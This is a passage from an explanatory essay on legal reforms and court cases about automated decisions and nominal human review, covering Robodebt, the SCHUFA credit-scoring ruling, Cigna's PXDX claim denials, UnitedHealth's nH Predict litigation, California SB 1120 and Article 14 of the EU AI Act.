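Some reforms address how the proposal got through Cabinet. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the question. The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had done this. Guidance from OPC, the office that drafts federal laws, now also makes clear that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision (*Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026).

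If these rules had existed in 2015, the government would probably have had to ask Parliament to approve averaging, and might well have lost the vote. But Parliament's approval would not have made averaging accurate, and the woman in the example would still have faced the same $5,200 bill for money she had needed and correctly claimed.

Australia has moved more slowly on a general law. The Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review and rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The government agreed to consider both, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and held a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 it was still assigning the Attorney-General to develop a framework (iTnews' *Feds move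 to regulate automated decision-making*). From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty requires privacy policies to describe the decisions that computer programs make with personal information (techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

Automation has spread. For much of a year, no official could override the algorithm that decided aged care funding, according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says the government's eventual fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". Barlow reports in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* that a bill to reform disability support would go further than Robodebt by letting software make decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement.

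Chaney's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones and provide a right to a fast review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

A power to override would have helped the Centrelink officers who could see mistakes but not correct them. A right to review would have helped less, because under Robodebt Centrelink already invited people to correct its figures, and most of those in the pilots never made contact. To protect them, the law would have needed to stop the agency from treating a failure to reply as proof of a debt. The Federal Court's declaration in the Amato case has roughly that effect for averaged income, but agencies using other automated systems may still treat an unanswered letter as agreement. A general rule would require the agency to collect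 evidence itself, for instance by asking the employer for payslips, as Centrelink officers did before 2015.

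## Credit scores and insurance denials: laws that ask whether a person really decided

Under Robodebt, the Australian government often raised debts that no official had examined. Lenders and health insurers usually keep a person in the decision chain, such as a loan officer or a doctor whose name appears on the refusal. It is then harder to prove that nobody reviewed the case, because the file records a human decision. Courts in Europe and the United States have had to decide how much that record proves.

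### SCHUFA and the refused loan

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics, assumes they will behave alike, and scores how likely the person is to repay. *Judgment of the Court* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

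Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even when nobody invokes it. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

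SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ with little protection. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA owed her no explanation of how it had scored her. The lender might owe her one, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

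### Why adding a signature does not help

Suppose a bank automatically refuses every applicant who scores below 60, and a regulator objects. The bank then hires a clerk to press "refuse" on each file. If only the last step counted legally, the clerk would turn an automated decision into a human one, and applicants would lose their rights under Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling focuses on how far the outcome depends on the score, so the clerk makes no difference if a low score still leads to refusal almost every time.

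The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a bank that runs its own model could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, but it would probably struggle. In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court had already found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

The SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. That finding can be hard to make. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may have copied the score, or they may have read the payslips and agreed with it. The bank could find out by hiding the score from some officers. If they refused only 600 of the same 1,000 from the documents alone, the score would account for about 380 refusals, compared with about 10 if they refused 970.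 A bank has little reason to run this test unless a court or regulator demands it.

Later rulings have applied the SCHUFA reasoning outside lending and strengthened the right to an explanation. Two weeks after that judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much the employment service's advisers relied on the result. In February 2025 the EU court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, whose automated credit check had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that the company had to explain intelligibly how it had used the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to an authority or court, which weighs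 the competing interests.

An explanation helps applicants find mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. But applicants still have to do the checking themselves, as people did under Robodebt, and many won't do that for a €10 phone contract.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review the claim first. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former staff.

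The system, called PXDX, uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each test or procedure. Software flags any claim whose diagnosis and procedure don't match, and doctors sign the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even the Israeli officer who described 20-second checks of proposed targets spent about 17 times as long on each name.

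The average could be misleading if the computer recorded only the final click. But one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 320 hours in that time and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, too little time to read a medical record.

Cigna normally had a nurse screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it. PXDX removed the nurse's step and kept the doctor's in name only. Before PXDX, though, Cigna had paid for many of these cheap tests without review, because reviewing and refusing a claim cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, so the refusals would have saved money only if nobody examined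 the claims. Robodebt's planned savings similarly depended on keeping officials out of the process.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these refusals. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Unlike the second Cigna doctor, who in effect only added a signature, the outside doctor was independent of the company and considered what the test was for.

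### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has just received a $350 bill may well avoid the next test.

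Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, defended it more directly. He said the list catches care that is unnecessary or even harmful, and that Cigna had a right to refuse those claims. Reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors and make insurance more expensive. His argument is reasonable if a test is never useful for the listed diagnosis, because nothing in the patient's file could change the decision, but it is weaker when the right decision depends on the patient. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for automatic refusal lacked even basic facts such as race and gender.

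Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so, which would mean 15,000 appeals from 300,000 refusals. If even one in ten of the other 285,000 refusals was wrong (an invented rate), 28,500 people would have been left with bills that Cigna owed. After the report on PXDX appeared, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a congressional committee chair, wrote to Cigna about the system. According to ProPublica, she cited Cigna's refusals to approve procedures in advance, about 80% of which were overturned on appeal. If those figures were any guide, she wrote, PXDX was leaving patients to pay for care that Cigna should have covered. The comparison is rough, because those were a different kind of refusal and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

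A proposed class action filed in California in July 2023 accuses Cigna of breaking state law by failing to examine claims individually. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PXDX. The judge later found that three plaintiffs had no standing to argue that PXDX had denied their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A refusal letter signed by a doctor doesn't show whether the decision came from a list, so patients may have to sue to find out.

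The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. In August, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff, leaving two. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the plaintiffs would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider class of patients, and both sides would finish their written arguments on this in March 2027. A similar suit over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

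### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a prediction rather than a fixed list. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the allegations. The plaintiffs, or relatives who have since died, had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. They needed care after a serious illness or injury, often in a nursing facility. Software called nH Predict estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a doctor's judgement, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended.

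Some of the allegations concern pressure on staff. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the health news site STAT found managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across many patients, staff could have given one patient five extra days only by taking them from others. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint also says UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the model.

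The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, which UnitedHealth denies. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. If patients appealed ten of 1,000 refusals and won nine, the other 990 could include hundreds of mistakes or almost none.

UnitedHealth says the software doesn't decide anything. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that staff use it as a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on federal criteria and the terms of the plan. Humana makes a similar defence in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a separate suit over nH Predict, saying that physician medical directors make any decision to refuse coverage, case by case.

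The Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal law on Medicare Advantage overrides state law, but it let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions", so the case now depends on whether they did. That question is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. A doctor who signs every refusal has the formal authority, but if he would lose his job for departing from the estimate, the managers who enforce it have most of the real authority.

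The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, may produce better evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether anyone designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how the company rewarded and assessed the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board found. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code and the data, but these matter little for command compression because the question is what people did with the estimate.

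The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2019. The rise is suspicious, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as software, so we can't tell from the figures which of these caused it. The order covers records from 2017 onwards, which should allow a comparison of how staff worked before and after the change.

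UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the main allegations and says that the court has not certified a class. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

### California's requirement that a clinician decide

California responded to such cases with the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025. The act bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data, and regulators can inspect it.

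A rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, where doctors already signed. The California act is stronger because it also requires the signing doctor to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the act does not set a minimum review time or require insurers to report how often their doctors disagree with the software, so an investigator would still need the insurer's internal records to prove a breach.

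Compliance would be expensive for an insurer with many small claims. At five minutes each, 300,000 refusals in two months would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 78 doctors. An insurer might reasonably decide to pay most of those claims instead, as Cigna once did. Patients would gain, although everyone's premiums would cover some unnecessary tests.

The act would probably not have helped the UnitedHealth plaintiffs even if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. Federal guidance from February 2024 provides some of the missing protection. It lets these insurers use software to assist with a decision but requires them to base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

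### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more general. It sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or that sets prices for health insurance. Claims refusals like Cigna's are not clearly on the list. The act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover Lavender and Maven.

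Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

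These requirements are sensible, but like the American directive on autonomous weapons, they mostly concern what a person is able to do. A loan officer with a clear explanation on the screen and full authority to approve loans could still click to refuse 200 applicants an hour. Awareness of the bias may not help much either, since training reduced only one of the two kinds of error in the experiments.

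Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person will add little if both look at the same two photographs and the same resemblance fools them. It would be better for one of them to check something else, such as whether the wanted person is already in prison.

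The act's preamble lets the system's operator be one of the two people, and suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks may be enough. If EU or national lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can also waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to detain someone because of a false match.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

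### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to the software when it is wrong and often override it when it is right. In his view, the policies also encourage governments to adopt software they could not otherwise defend, because they can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. When that person misses one, they are blamed instead of the people who bought the system.

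Green writes about governments, but the argument also fits Cigna's refusals well. The letter to van Terheyden carried a doctor's signature and used the language of medical judgement. A letter that said "our list does not match your test with your diagnosis" would have been more honest and easier to challenge. Lawmakers had required the doctor's review to protect patients, but in practice it made an automatic refusal look like a clinical opinion.

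He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who bore much of the fault in Australia. But officials can reduce such a review to a formality. The Australian officials who left averaging out of their Cabinet proposal would have been tempted to leave it out of a public justification too.

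There is also evidence that people can oversee software under the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to a child and staff decided whether to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look at other records.

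A person in the chain can also do things that Green's test does not capture, such as consider facts the software has no field for. Someone refused a loan may want to explain that she has just started a new job. Article 22 protects her chance to do so by guaranteeing human intervention and the right to be heard, but this protection is useful only if the person listening can change the result.

More recent evidence favours Green. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is hard to see in a single application, which makes the result less surprising. It shows up in the pattern across hundreds of decisions, which an auditor can examine but a loan officer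 seldom sees.

Experiments also cannot show how often doctors or loan officers overrule software in their ordinary work, and companies have little reason to publish the figure. No such rate for PXDX or nH Predict appears to have become public by late 2026. Records from the Minnesota case might reveal the rate for nH Predict, if they show how often coverage ended on a date other than the one the software projected, and whether the doctor who signed the refusal had opened the patient's file.
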